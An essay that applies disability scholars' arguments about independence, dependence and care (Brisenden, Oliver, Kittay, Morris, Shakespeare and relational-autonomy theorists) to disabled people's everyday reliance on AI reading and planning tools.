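# Disability scholarship's critique of independence and what it implies for reliance on AI

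## What the dispute over dependence is about

Disability scholars study disability as a social and political matter, not only a medical one, and many of them are disabled themselves. They mostly agree that needing a lot of help does not by itself make a person worse off, though the ordinary meaning of independence, managing without help, suggests that it does. They argue that everyone relies on other people, and that the things worth worrying about are who controls the help and what happens when it fails. This is one of their oldest arguments, and they developed it with nursing homes, wheelchairs and paid attendants in mind. It now also applies to AI, because many disabled people get daily help from AI systems, while companies that build those systems have written rules to stop users from depending on them too much.

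Two invented cases illustrate the dispute. In the first, a blind woman who lives alone photographs her letters with her phone, and an AI app reads them aloud, including bank statements, hospital appointments and junk mail. Before she had the app, she had to wait for a sighted friend to visit and read them to her, which meant the friend learned her bank balance.

Many real people do this. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, drew on a 2025 survey that reached 290 blind and low-vision users of AI image-description tools. Of these, 93% used the tools to read text, and 51% used them at least once a day. Early apps of this kind captioned photos, often poorly. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) followed an earlier diary study by the same researchers, in which only 101 of 316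 descriptions matched what a human would have said. Developers have since added multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, and people now use the apps for harder tasks, such as reading the result of a pregnancy test.

The second case is a man with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which can make it hard to start tasks, stay on them and keep them in order). Each morning he types everything on his mind into a chatbot, which turns it into a timetable. He knows how to write one himself, but before he used the chatbot he seldom managed to, and bills went unpaid.

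He has counterparts too. In CHADD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Live Better with ADHD*, adults from the US ADHD organisation's peer support groups report using ChatGPT and an app called Goblin Tools to plan and to break down complex tasks. The app's maker, Bram de Buyser, said in KSL's *People with ADHD are turning to AI apps to help with tasks* that he wanted to help people with two minutes of the day they would otherwise struggle with, not to offer a cure. One user in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic people's use of the chatbot, praised it because it "lets you outsource your executive functions", meaning the mental work of starting and organising tasks. Pete Wright, who makes podcasts about ADHD, writes in Take Control ADHD's *The Age of Agents* that an AI agent has started showing him what his day holds before he asks. He is now getting specific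 about which work he still wants to do himself.

The woman cannot read print at all, but the man can sometimes plan a day, so an onlooker might feel that the chatbot spares him an effort he ought to make. Much of the dispute is about whether the onlooker is right.

### Reliance, dependence, interdependence

To rely on a person, tool or service is to act on the expectation that it will do its part. The woman relies on the app when she throws a letter away because the app read it out as advertising. Everyone relies on many people and things in this sense, from pharmacists to bus timetables, and hardly anyone objects.

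Dependence is narrower than reliance in general. It is reliance that a person could not end without serious loss, because no adequate substitute is at hand. How often someone uses a tool, or how much she likes it, does not settle whether she depends on it. If three other apps read print equally well, the woman does not depend on the one she uses, though she may depend on having some such app. If the friend has moved away and the other apps garble her bank's layout, she depends on this one. The man likewise depends on his tool if he can't go back to a paper planner or to a sister who phones at nine, and if being without the tool would mean losing his job, for example, rather than an hour.

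Some users call their own reliance on AI a dependency. One person with ADHD, whose account appears in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), had made the chatbot their main tool for processing thoughts and conceded having "formed a kind of dependency on that". The user defended it, saying that people underestimate how hard it is to spend every day masking, or hiding one's real self from others. Another person in the study used ChatGPT while recovering from childhood trauma and lost that support entirely when a model update changed the responses. Both people depended on ChatGPT, but the word "dependence" doesn't distinguish the relief one describes from the loss the other had no say in. These two accounts don't show how common either experience is.

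People are interdependent when they rely on one another and each contributes, though not always equally or at the same time. A woman and her friend are interdependent if the friend reads the woman's letters to her and she minds the friend's children. A father and his small daughter are also interdependent if she will look after him in forty years. It is less clear whether a woman and an app company are interdependent or simply trading when the company provides a service in return for her money or data.

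### Two things people mean by independence

"Independence" can mean self-sufficiency, which is doing things without help, or self-direction, which is deciding what happens, with whatever help that takes. People on both sides of the dispute shift between these two senses.

Disabled activists have long understood independence as control. Judy Heumann, one of the movement's pioneers, described independent living as "being in control of how things are done", as quoted in the Berkeley Daily Planet's *Center for Independent Living Still Strong at 35* (2007). The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017), which interprets the right to live independently in the UN's disability convention, also warns against reading independent living solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. It gives everyday examples of what a person should control,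 such as when to go to bed, whether to keep a pet and whether to have candles on the table.

A person can have either kind of independence without the other. A man in a residential home may wash, dress and feed himself, while the staff decide when he eats dinner, when he can go out and who shares his room. He is fairly self-sufficient but has little control over his life. A lawyer with no movement below the neck may run her own life while relying on assistants to dress her, drive her to court and type what she dictates.

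The blind woman who uses the app has exchanged a friend's help for a company's, so the app does not make her self-sufficient, though an advertiser might say it does. Her gain is mostly in self-direction, because she can read what she likes when she likes, and her friend no longer sees her bank balance. If the company then changes the app to skip letters it classes as junk, she still gets as much help and does as much for herself as before, but she loses some control over what she reads and may never find out.

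Users do seem to care who else sees their sensitive material. Hanuschock and Silverman report how users of description tools would want such material read to them. If the AI tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% preferred it to a human reader. If it shared them with a tech company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users did. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may well be less careful in practice than their answers suggest. Still, the tool gave the same help in both scenarios, and the only difference was who else saw the material.

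### Where the need for help comes from

Most views about help depend on a view of why a person needs it. On the medical model of disability, a disabled person's disadvantages come from the state of their body or mind. On the social model, they come from the way a society shuts out people with certain bodies and minds, whether through deliberate segregation or the design of buildings and jobs. *It's MY life* (Bracking and Cowan, 1998), a guide for disabled people in Gateshead, England, illustrates the difference with a bus. A person with cerebral palsy who thinks in terms of the medical model says that their condition keeps them off the bus, while one who thinks in terms of the social model says that the bus is inaccessible.

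The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group of disabled people, gave the social model its sharpest early form. Writing for the group, Finkelstein (1975), in *Fundamental Principles of Disability*, separated two things that most people ran together. Impairment is a missing or defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body. Disability is the disadvantage that arises when a society takes little or no account of people with impairments and so excludes them from ordinary activities. Finkelstein pointed to people who wear glasses. They have an impairment, but they are no poorer than their neighbours, because society does not exclude them as it excludes people who are blind or who use wheelchairs. (They also depend on their glasses, often completely, and nobody urges them to cut down.)

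Both models fit the blind woman's trouble with her post. The medical model attributes it to her inability to see the print, and the social model to her bank's choice to send print. The man with ADHD is a harder case for the social model. Employers and public offices could make his life easier with shorter forms and clearer deadlines, but it is hard to picture a society in which trouble with starting tasks would not disadvantage anyone. Critics have made similar points for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, several of them think that extreme versions of the social model implausibly understate the effects of impairment itself, while defenders reply that the British version only reserves the word "disability" for the social part and makes no claim about how much impairment matters. Hardly anyone defends the medical model explicitly, though doctors and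 philosophers often adopt parts of it without noticing.

Accepting either model doesn't settle which remedy to use. Someone who blames the bank can still welcome the app, at least until the bank changes its practices.

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, including the habit of treating nondisabled people's ways of doing things as the standard for everyone. In one blunt example, the University of California at Berkeley hesitated when Ed Roberts, a young man with almost no functional movement, applied to study there. According to Access Living's *Independent Living History*, the university said, "We've tried cripples before and it didn't work." Subtler examples are more open to argument, such as whether it is ableist to think better of a man with ADHD when he struggles through the morning with a paper planner than when he asks a chatbot for help.

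### Berkeley and the invention of personal assistance

The university did admit Roberts, in 1962. He had caught polio as a teenager and spent most of his time in an iron lung, a machine that breathed for him. It weighed 800 pounds, more than the floors of any student residence could bear, so he lived in the campus hospital, Cowell. A state programme provided for attendants, and Roberts hired, trained and fired them himself. A history from Montana's health department (DPHHS) singles this out as very important.

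Other severely disabled students moved in, and by 1969 there were twelve. In *The History of the Berkeley Center for Independent Living (CIL)*, Zukas (1975) describes a sheltered place, rather like the institutions where disabled people usually went. But the residents compared notes and came to see how far medical and rehabilitation professionals controlled their lives. That year a rehabilitation counsellor tried to evict two of them, and the residents fought her and won. She had objected to the two students' educational goals, which she considered unfeasible, and to their way of life, which she considered improper, but not to how much help they needed.

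In the autumn of 1969 most of the residents organised their own university class, "Strategies of Independent Living". The class produced a list of what they would need to leave the hospital: people to help them get up, dress and cook; fast wheelchair repair; and someone to help them deal with the university and the benefits offices. The list did not include learning to dress unaided. In 1970 they used federal money to open the Physically Disabled Students' Program, which had a staff of nine. Five of the staff, including the director, had extensive disabilities or were blind. The programme referred attendants to students who needed them, and it soon also found readers for blind students, who did roughly what the woman's app does now.

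So many people from outside the university asked for help that the organisers planned a parallel organisation for the whole community. The Center for Independent Living was formally established in March 1972. Popular accounts often name Roberts as its founder, but Berkeleyside (2022), a local news site, reports that his name is not on the incorporation papers and that he returned to Berkeley in 1974 to direct the Center.

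The movement's alternative to the institution is personal assistance, in which the disabled person recruits the assistant, gives the instructions and controls the money that pays for the work. In the older model of care, as Bracking and Cowan describe it, the carer may do the same tasks but decides which ones need doing and when. British activists visited America and set up their own centres in the early 1980s, first in Hampshire and Derbyshire. The Hampshire founders gained control of the money that their local authority had been spending to keep them in residential care. In 1988 the British government created the Independent Living Fund, which paid disabled people cash for assistants. It budgeted £5 million a year for 400 to 500 people, but by the end of 1992 the fund was spending £97 million on about 18,000. Some of that growth must reflect how little help of any kind people had before,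 so it does not reliably measure how much they wanted control.

### Why AI developers worry

Disability activists were concerned about people who had plenty of help but no control over it, while AI developers worry, with reason, about people who might accept too much help. A company can change or withdraw a model overnight, as the user recovering from trauma discovered. People may also fail to learn to do what the model does for them. Participants in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) raised over-reliance as a risk, particularly for less experienced software developers. And a company that earns more when people use its product more has an incentive to make it hard to leave.

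A reliance norm is a rule about how far an AI system may let people rely on it. It can appear in a company's guidelines, in a law, or in a measure that researchers use to score conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models may disempower their users, contains a norm of the third kind. At level zero of its dependence scale, which means no sign of concern, the user treats the AI as one resource among many and "can function normally without access".

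Read literally, the wording excludes the blind woman from that level whenever the app is down and she can't read a hospital letter. Applied to wheelchairs, it would exclude wheelchair users too. The researchers were presumably looking for problems such as lives that have narrowed around a chatbot, and a sensible rater might still place her at that level. But by that wording, people are doing well if they can manage without the tool. That is the standard of self-sufficiency, which the students at Cowell had rejected.

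The first dispute is over whether dependence is bad in itself or only when something else is wrong with it. If it is bad only in some cases, someone has to say what separates legitimate reliance from capture, meaning dependence that leaves a provider free to worsen the terms or steer the person, who has no effective way to leave, have a say or get a remedy. The woman whose app starts skipping letters without telling her may be heading towards capture. The second dispute is over who decides in her case and in the man's: the user, the company, a legislature, or organisations run by disabled people.

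## The arguments against self-sufficiency as an ideal

People who argue against self-sufficiency as an ideal disagree about much else, and some of their premises are in tension. British and American activists wanted control over the help they received. Mike Oliver, a disabled sociologist, wanted to explain why disabled people had so little control. Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter will always need help with everything, thought the disability movement had itself become too attached to independence.

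### Independence as control over help

Simon Brisenden, who appears among the early figures of British independent living in *From Le Court to Strasbourg*, put the activists' argument briefly in *A Charter for Personal Care* (1989). Brisenden held that independence does not depend on a person's physical or intellectual capacity to look after herself. She is independent if she gets help when she needs it and in the way she needs it. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

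1. Independence is worth having because an independent person decides how her own life goes.
2. She can decide that while other people do the physical work, so long as she chooses who helps her, when and how.
3. Someone who does all the physical work alone may still decide very little.
4. So a person who needs help can have what makes independence worth having, and she loses it when other people control the help.

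The activists had good evidence that a person can decide how a task is done without doing it. A more expert helper can leave that person with less control. In *Helpful*, a chapter of *Help*, Shakespeare (2000) quotes Laura Hershey, an American activist who hired and trained her own attendants. A new attendant would sometimes insist that the lifting technique from her training course was better than Hershey's, and Hershey could almost always talk her out of it. Colorado's Medicaid scheme, which paid for attendants, required state-certified nursing assistants with 80 hours of training, a rule Hershey resented. Jenny Morris, a disabled British researcher, found something similar in interviews in the early 1990s. People with real control over hiring preferred assistants with few or no qualifications, because nurses and former carers had set ideas about how to do things.

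Even a confident employer has limited control, though. Kate Cooney, whom Shakespeare also quotes, wrote that "your carer has to run parts of your body for you", and that anyone who insisted on having it done exactly her own way would be ridiculously demanding. Sian Vasey had a rota of paid assistants and much preferred it to her earlier life, which she called a "panicky wilderness of stifling dependencies". But she still found holidays difficult and thought it would be hard to move to another area. Control therefore comes in degrees, and money for assistants does not buy all of it. This doesn't refute Brisenden, since nondisabled people don't have complete control over their lives either.

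A defender of self-sufficiency would do better to attack the opening premise, because plenty of people like doing things for themselves. They enjoy the skill or the privacy and would miss it even if they had a perfect assistant. Brisenden could accept this, since nothing in the charter would stop a woman from making her own tea if she wanted to. He rejects the idea that she ought to. Shakespeare complains that traditional services counted dressing and making tea as "independent living skills" and so pushed people to spend effort on them that they might have put to better use. The activists see doing a task unaided as one of many things a person may choose to spend her energy on.

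The argument also assumes that anyone, whatever their impairment, can make choices. Shakespeare lists this among the key premises of independent living, and Kittay later objected to this assumption.

### Dependency as something societies produce

Brisenden's argument leaves open why so many disabled people lacked control in the first place. Oliver (1988), in *Social Policy and Disability*, a paper he gave at an OECD symposium and reworked as a book chapter the following year, blamed social arrangements:

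1. Nobody in an industrial society manages without other people. Disabled people rely on others to a different degree, but not in a different way.
2. Only some of the people who rely on others end up poor, powerless and labelled as dependants.
3. Disabled people end up there because of what employers, legislators, professionals and charities do.
4. Those groups could act differently while disabled people's bodies stayed the same.
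5. So the harm does not come from needing help.

Oliver's economic account starts with factories, whose fixed hours and fast machines shut out many people who had found a place in slower work. Workhouses and asylums took in those who could not or would not work. In the 1980s the British government still paid for aids that made an individual disabled worker more acceptable to employers, but Ford could not have claimed a grant to make its assembly line usable by everyone.

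The services that were supposed to help made matters worse. Professionals decided when they would come to help someone dress or use the toilet, and which tasks were part of their job. Special schools took children out of lessons for physiotherapy and hospital appointments, and the children learned to think of themselves as ill. Charities gave people things they had not asked for, including a wheelchair designed by Lord Snowdon that no paralysed person could use. A disabled person who turned down such a gift risked confirming the belief that they had a "chip on their shoulder".

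Oliver points out that if a dependant is someone economically unproductive whom others support, the British Royal Family qualifies, yet only its fiercest critics use the word. Oliver also notes that the professionals who serve disabled people rely on them for jobs and salaries, but nobody assesses the professionals for dependency. The label therefore seems to reflect a person's status, and not simply how much they rely on others.

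Oliver's argument is open to a common objection to strong versions of the social model, that they understate impairment. A fairer society would change who washes a woman who cannot wash herself, when they do it and how politely, but she would still need the help. The problem arises partly because Oliver uses "dependency" in two senses. He begins with the everyday sense of being unable to do things for oneself, and ends by claiming that only services that give users choice and control can permanently remove dependency. Such services would remove other people's power over whoever needs help with washing, but not the need itself, so by the end of the paper he must mean that power when he writes "dependency". On this reading, his conclusion is close to Brisenden's, though he adds an explanation for it.

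*A Genealogy of Dependency* (Fraser and Gordon, 1994) helps explain how the word "dependency" came to have several meanings in American welfare politics. It distinguishes four kinds. A person can be economically dependent, relying on someone else for a living, or can lack a separate legal identity, as married women once did. A people can be politically dependent, under an outside ruler. "Dependent" can also describe someone's character as weak-willed or needy.

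Fraser and Gordon find that the last meaning is fairly new. Dictionaries record no pejorative use of "dependency" before the early twentieth century, although it was already shameful to ask for public relief. In preindustrial England, a dependant was someone who worked for somebody else for a living, as most men and women did, and independence meant owning enough property not to work. Then white workingmen who wanted civil and electoral rights began to claim that earning a wage made them independent, although they relied on their employers and on their wives' unpaid work at home. People outside wage labour, such as paupers, slaves and housewives, came to stand for dependence, and writers increasingly attributed their position to their character.

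In the 1890s American reformers started to say "dependent" instead of "pauper" to spare poor children the stigma, but the stigma moved to the new word. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made Dependent Personality Disorder an official diagnosis. Meanwhile, hardly anyone called people dependent for drawing a Social Security pension or receiving help with a mortgage.

This history makes it harder to defend the modern attitude as plain common sense, because for centuries common sense was different. It doesn't prove that the attitude is mistaken. People in hierarchical societies also accepted serfdom, which we don't count in its favour, and Fraser and Gordon themselves say that nobody can learn from a genealogy how to respond politically. They also draw a better diagnosis from Edward Sparer, a lawyer in the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. Sparer thought that whether it is bad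 to rely on a welfare cheque depends on whether a better source of income is available. He thought the real trouble was that claimants depended on "the whim of the caseworker".

### Dependence as part of every life

Brisenden and Oliver both keep independence as the goal and change what it means. Kittay thinks that the goal itself is suspect. Her book *Love's Labor* (1999) made the general case, and Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, applied it to the disability movement. Her daughter Sesha, who was then 40, does not speak, read or write, and cannot do anything for herself without assistance. She loves music, bathing, good food and company. Kittay's argument runs:

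1. Everyone needs years of care as a child, and anyone may need it again through illness, disability or old age.
2. Some people need it all their lives, and no accommodation or law against discrimination would make them self-supporting.
3. With good care, those people can live joyful and dignified lives.
4. So dependence does not deprive a life of dignity, and an ideal that implies it does is false of some people and a fiction about the rest.

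Everyone begins life dependent, but this shows only that dependence is common, and common things can still be bad. Sesha's life matters more to the argument because she depends on others for almost everything and, by the account of her mother, Kittay, her life goes well. Someone who thinks dependence is bad in itself has to say that it makes Sesha worse off, beyond the harm of her seizures and any harm from her other impairments. A critic could answer that Kittay is not impartial, but she has watched Sesha's life for forty years, and most people with opinions about such lives lack that experience.

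Kittay also argues that care is valuable and not merely useful. She uses "care" to mean both a kind of work and an attitude of concern for the other person. The work without the attitude is not good care, because an inattentive helper will miss what the other person needs. Kittay does not count help as care at all if it is no use to the person. She retells an interview in which the comedian Richard Pryor said that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never been able to trust anyone, and he had to learn once he needed another person's help to cross a room. Pryor's remark shows that being unable to manage alone can bring someone a good that he lacked before, though it proves little about other people with the disease, many of whom presumably trusted their friends already.

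Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist, extends the argument to carers. She calls the need for care of children, and of many ill, old and disabled people, inevitable dependency. Whoever looks after them needs money, time and support to do so, which she calls derivative dependency. A mother who gives up her job to look after a disabled son relies on somebody else's income because he relies on her. Her dependence comes from law and custom, which hand the work to families and leave them to pay for it, rather than from biology. In *The human condition*, an interview published by Eurozine, Fineman says that "the family is the way we privatize dependency". Kittay similarly argues in *Love's Labor* that a society owes its carers support so that they can care for others without ruining themselves.

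Fineman (2000), in *Cracking the Foundational Myths*, dismisses independence, autonomy and self-sufficiency as "ideological placebos". She argues that society's winners owe much of their success to family advantages and an unequal distribution of goods. A man who thinks of himself as self-made has usually received years of unpaid care from women and perhaps tax relief.

Mia Mingus, an American writer and organiser, brought a related idea into disability activism. By January 2010 she was giving talks on it around the country, according to Feministing's *The “myth of independence”* (2010). In a passage reproduced by Stimpunks, she rejects the myth that everyone can and should do everything alone, and says she is fighting for "an interdependence that embraces need and tells the truth". In her view, the disability rights movement instead rallies behind independence.

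The contrast is partly one of wording, since Judy Heumann had long before called independence "a mind process not contingent upon a normal body". But Mingus does depart from the older movement in wanting groups to take responsibility for making things accessible, instead of leaving each disabled person to secure and manage her own access. She acknowledges that this is hard, saying in an interview with New Suns that there are "miles and miles of bare land" between the theory of interdependence and the practice.

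### Care against control

Many disabled people would object to Kittay's defence of care. Richard Wood, who directed the British Council of Disabled People, wrote in 1991 that disabled people had never asked for care, and that many of them saw it as a tool others used to manage their lives. Morris (2001), in *Impairment and disability*, shows how the concept had affected research. In the 1980s, feminists who studied the unpaid work of looking after relatives divided women into "carers" and "dependents". They set out to defend the carers' economic interests and treated the dependents, many of whom were also women, mainly as the reason carers could not take jobs. Some of the researchers proposed putting the dependents in residential homes.

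Morris sees the same thing in the later concern about "young carers", the children of disabled parents. If a child helps his mother put on her shoes, people conclude that the two have swapped roles. Morris replies that needing help with shoes does not affect a woman's ability to love and look after her son. In many of the cases that researchers and journalists described, the mother had a legal right to practical help at home but was not getting it, and the child got an award for courage instead. One local group was supporting 17 disabled mothers whose children the authorities had taken or were threatening to take.

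Kittay objects that the ideal of control leaves out people like Sesha, who cannot recruit an assistant, draw up a rota or manage a budget. If dignity lies in making decisions, Sesha has little claim to it. Heumann may be right that independence belongs to the mind and not the body, but somebody still has to do the washing, dressing and toileting, and Kittay also worries that these assistants become "mere instruments" of another person's control.

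Some disabled people sympathize with both sides. A writer in Ragged Edge, an American disability magazine, objects to a theorist who associates disability with "extreme dependency" and assumes that care is benevolent. The writer is equally uneasy with physically disabled leaders who take their own cognitive abilities for granted and presume to speak for people with cognitive impairments.

Morris has a better answer on severe cognitive disability than Kittay's criticism suggests. She visited a young man at the residential school where he had lived since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff told her that he had no way of indicating yes or no, and he slept through much of the day. When she saw him again, he had left school and was attending a day centre. He now said yes by looking straight at a person and no by looking away, and he no longer slept during the day. Morris concludes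 that anyone can express preferences, whatever their impairment, and that care is unethical if it does not help people take part in decisions about their own lives.

If Morris is right, some degree of self-direction is possible for people whom others have assumed incapable of it. Sesha clearly has preferences too. It's less clear that the conclusion holds for everyone, and one young man's case cannot establish that it does. His case also supports Kittay more than Morris perhaps intended. His right to communicate was no use to him until the people around him learned how he said yes. To learn that, someone had to watch him with the close attention Kittay describes.

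Kittay recommends cooperative, respectful and attentive relations in place of paternalism, but a person whose carer is neither respectful nor attentive needs someone to complain to and some way to get a different carer. Morris's insistence on rights serves that person better. Morris and Kittay can both be right about the failure that worries them. They disagree more sharply about what to put first when a carer's judgement and a person's apparent wishes differ, and neither offers a formula for deciding.

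### Shakespeare's attempt to hold both

Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist, tried to combine the two positions. He accepts most of the activists' criticism of care. He thinks some defenders of care idealise carers and treat looking after people as women's natural calling, while people who receive care may feel that others have taken over and are speaking for them. To them, an appeal to interdependence can sound rather idealistic when they want the choice that everyone else already has.

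Shakespeare is nearly as critical of independence. The movement acts collectively but asks for an individual solution, in which each person has a budget and a set of employees. Not everyone wants that. Older people in Colin Barnes's British focus groups were unenthusiastic about employing personal assistants. Some did not want strangers to do intimate tasks, and some did not want to be employers. People who had used such schemes were more positive, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the reluctance. Shakespeare also shares Kittay's concern about the workers. At the time, British law classed assistants in private homes as domestic servants and excluded them from the limits on working hours. Most disabled employers paid rather more than the minimum wage, but few of the assistants had job security or a pension.

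He proposes "negotiated autonomy", in which people work out how they will live with the others they inevitably rely on. Civil rights laws, accessible housing and funded assistance come first. He thinks the care theorists' values have something to add once those are in place, because people still need friends and neighbours, and a world of separate employers would be bleak.

One of his practical examples is KeyRing, an agency in North London that paid part-time workers, partly in free housing, to spend 10 to 12 hours a week supporting small networks of people with learning difficulties. It could run a network of ten people for the cost of one place in residential care. He also likes local exchange schemes, in which members do each other small favours without owing anything to one particular person. He believes that harmful dependency sets in when people get stuck in the role of helper or helped,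 and these schemes let them swap.

The order of priorities is the most useful part of this, because it means a local authority should not offer neighbours' kindness as a substitute for a legal right to assistance. But "negotiated autonomy" remains underdeveloped as a theory. Negotiation suits people who can state terms and walk away, and Shakespeare admits that some people may not be capable of the negotiation and responsibility involved in employing assistants. Someone else has to negotiate for them, and the idea does not specify who. Philosophers who work on relational autonomy, the view that governing one's own life depends on relations with others, have taken that question further.

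### Too general to guide anyone?

Most of these writers say at some point that everyone depends on others. A sceptic can agree and ask what follows. If the claim is true of a chief executive, a baby and a prisoner, nobody can use it to decide which of them needs a change in their circumstances.

It can also blur differences that matter. Shakespeare suggested that we might come to see disabled people's limitations as not qualitatively different from anyone else's, and Morris rejected this outright. She argues that relying on someone to bathe you is different from relying on a mechanic to service your car. You want competence and respect from both, but in the bath you are naked and a stronger, fully dressed person is standing over you. More intimate help creates more scope for abuse, but also more scope for a good helper to protect the person's rights. Kittay makes almost the same point about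 farmers, whom people rely on for food but never meet, while a carer is in the house and directly controls the details of someone's day.

I don't think the sceptic wins, but only because the general claim that everyone relies on others supports less than its defenders sometimes suppose. It shows only that relying on other people doesn't in itself mean something is wrong with a person's life, since otherwise something would be wrong with everybody's. Deciding which reliance needs attention takes more specific facts, such as how intimate the help is, how much power the helper has and how easily the person could go elsewhere. Fineman seems to have recognised some of this difficulty. *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (Fineman, 2017) bases its theory on vulnerability, which it describes as universal and constant, but stresses that vulnerability shows itself differently in different people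 and often leaves them in very different positions.

Vague ideals are also open to political misuse, and independence has been misused at least as much as interdependence. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 names "independent living" and "economic self-sufficiency" among the nation's goals, as though they went together. Kittay points out that its opening findings also cite the billions of dollars that dependency costs the country. *Distorted Ideals* (2001) attributes the political appeal of independent living to a society's commitment to economic self-reliance, and argues that the ideal oversimplifies and distorts the lives of disabled and nondisabled people alike. In a later paper on British policy, Morris warns that politicians had used the movement's own concepts, including independent living, in ways that disadvantaged disabled people. A government can justify cutting someone's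 support by appealing to independence, or just as easily by saying that her neighbours should help because society is interdependent.

### Dependence that is bad under fair conditions

A harder objection is that, although society is to blame for much of the difficulty of depending on others, some of it would remain even if society did everything right. A woman with well-paid assistants she chose herself, an accessible home and courteous officials may still have to wait when an assistant's train is late. Better funding would not remove Cooney's problem of having someone else run parts of her body. Kittay mentions emergencies and equipment failures as moments when disabled people are vulnerable whatever their formal rights. She also concedes that some dependence is "unnecessary and stultifying", though she blames unjust institutions for it.

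Kindness can also produce harmful dependence. Suppose a young man's parents gladly cook every meal for him until he is thirty. He could easily have learned to cook, now wishes he had, and will struggle when they die. Everyone involved was fair and loving, but it would be odd to say there was nothing wrong with his dependence.

The best reply is that the losses in these examples do not come with every case of dependence. The woman has to wait and gives up some privacy, and the young man missed out on a skill he could have had and would have valued. These losses are real, and Morris, who insists that disabled people must be free to talk about pain and illness, would not want anyone to explain them all away as society's fault. But people who wear glasses suffer almost none of them, and Sesha never had a chance to become self-supporting, so she did not lose that chance.

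An opponent could make the weaker claim that dependence always counts against a life a little, because a dependent person stands to lose something serious if the help stops. The reason is true by definition, but standing to lose something is different from losing it, and having nothing to lose does not make people better off. Before the blind woman had an app to read her letters, no software company could have hurt her by withdrawing one, but she had to wait for her friend to read them. Depending on the app exposed her to that risk and let her read her post without waiting. If the risk is too great, a second app that reads equally well or a guarantee from the company would reduce it, but reading fewer letters would not help her.

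### What the arguments prove

Together, the arguments show that dependence is not harmful in itself. Depending on help does not mean that a person is worse off for it or ought to need less. People who depend on others for nearly everything can still direct their own lives, as Brisenden argued. Much of the harm blamed on dependence comes from the terms on which people get help, and those terms could be changed. Kittay's evidence suggests that even a person who can direct very little can have a good life in other people's care.

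The arguments do not prove that any particular case of dependence is harmless, or that fair terms remove every drawback. They give no reason to prefer more dependence to less where a person could manage either way, or to think that skills don't matter to the people who lose them. They also don't show that control is enough, since a person who controls her help today can lose it tomorrow.

Kittay's claim about the value of care is the one most likely to be applied too broadly. The trust and affection she describes require a helper who notices and responds to the other person. Her argument therefore does not support a company that sells help and describes its customers' reliance as a caring relationship. The company would have to show that the relationship has those qualities or defend the reliance on other grounds.

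## Autonomy that rests on other people

Brisenden's argument suits someone who makes her own decisions and needs other people only to carry them out. The man with ADHD gets help earlier, while he is still working out what to do. When the chatbot puts the bank ahead of the laundry and leaves out a call to his brother, it makes some of his decisions for him, or comes close to doing so. Kittay's daughter Sesha needs other people even to work out what would be good for her. Anyone who holds that people can direct their lives with help has to explain how much of the thinking a helper can do before the life stops being the person's own.

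Philosophers who write about relational autonomy have tried to explain this. By autonomy they mean self-government, or acting on motives, reasons and values that are one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted the idea because they associated it with the self-made man who needs nobody. Later feminists sought to reclaim it, partly because it helped them describe what oppression does to people. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of the new theories in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). In all of these theories, autonomy does not require self-sufficiency, and in most, relationships and social position also shape who people are.

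Relational theories of autonomy differ on what other people contribute to it. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) explains that on a causally relational theory, relationships help a person develop autonomy and keep exercising it. Similarly, a teacher causes a pupil to know French, and the pupil can still speak it after the teacher dies. On a constitutively relational theory, a person's relationships or social standing are part of what her autonomy is, in the way that having a living husband is part of what makes a woman his wife, so she stops being married when he dies.

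Suppose the staff of a care home have worn down a resident's confidence until she no longer makes plans. Causal and constitutive theorists can both say that she has lost autonomy. Now suppose she has kept her confidence and her plans, but the staff still decide everything. A causal theorist would probably have to call her autonomous but unfree. A constitutive theorist can say that she has lost her autonomy and could regain it if the home changed its rules, even if nothing in her mind changed.

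Some relational theorists reject independence altogether. Jennifer Nedelsky, a legal theorist, calls it "mythic", though she also describes autonomy as finding one's own law. In Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Marilyn Friedman replies to Nedelsky that if autonomy can be a way of interacting with other people, so can independence, and that members of dominated groups may have good reason to keep independence as an aim. The students at Cowell relied on attendants for nearly everything, but they still had good reason to want the independence they sought from the rehabilitation counsellor.

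### Christman, Oshana and Westlund

In the procedural theory of the American political philosopher John Christman, a person's autonomy depends on how she came to want something, with no limits on what she may want. She must be competent to reflect, and the desire must be authentic, meaning that she would not be alienated from it if she reflected critically on how she acquired it. A review of Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes alienation as feeling constrained by a trait and firmly wanting to repudiate it. She doesn't have to be able to give the desire up. A woman who could never bring herself to leave her church may still be autonomous in belonging to it.

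The history matters because of cases like a hypnotist who plants a desire along with wholehearted approval of it. A theory that looks only at the person's present state of mind has to call that desire her own, whereas Christman can ask how she would react on learning about the hypnotist. (Anthropic's endorsement test, on which reliance is acceptable if the user would approve of it on reflection, belongs to the same family.)

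But the reflection Christman requires is hypothetical. The reviewer objects that someone who has never examined her life could count as fully autonomous, and that other people could decide on her behalf that she would have approved. This is awkward for Christman, who wants people to speak for themselves. Paul Benson, another philosopher of autonomy, describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look, and who spends a lot of time and money trying to acquire it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she probably wouldn't object to them if someone explained where they came from. She therefore passes Christman's test, though many feminists think she shouldn't.

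Marina Oshana looks at the person's circumstances instead. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, a self-governing person has authority over her choices, actions and relationships, and her social roles and relations must give her the power to exercise it. Oshana argues that a wife who happily defers to her husband in everything lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Conversely, a prisoner who would rather go back to jail becomes autonomous on release, provided he can reason well enough, because wanting to go back doesn't put him under anyone's control again.

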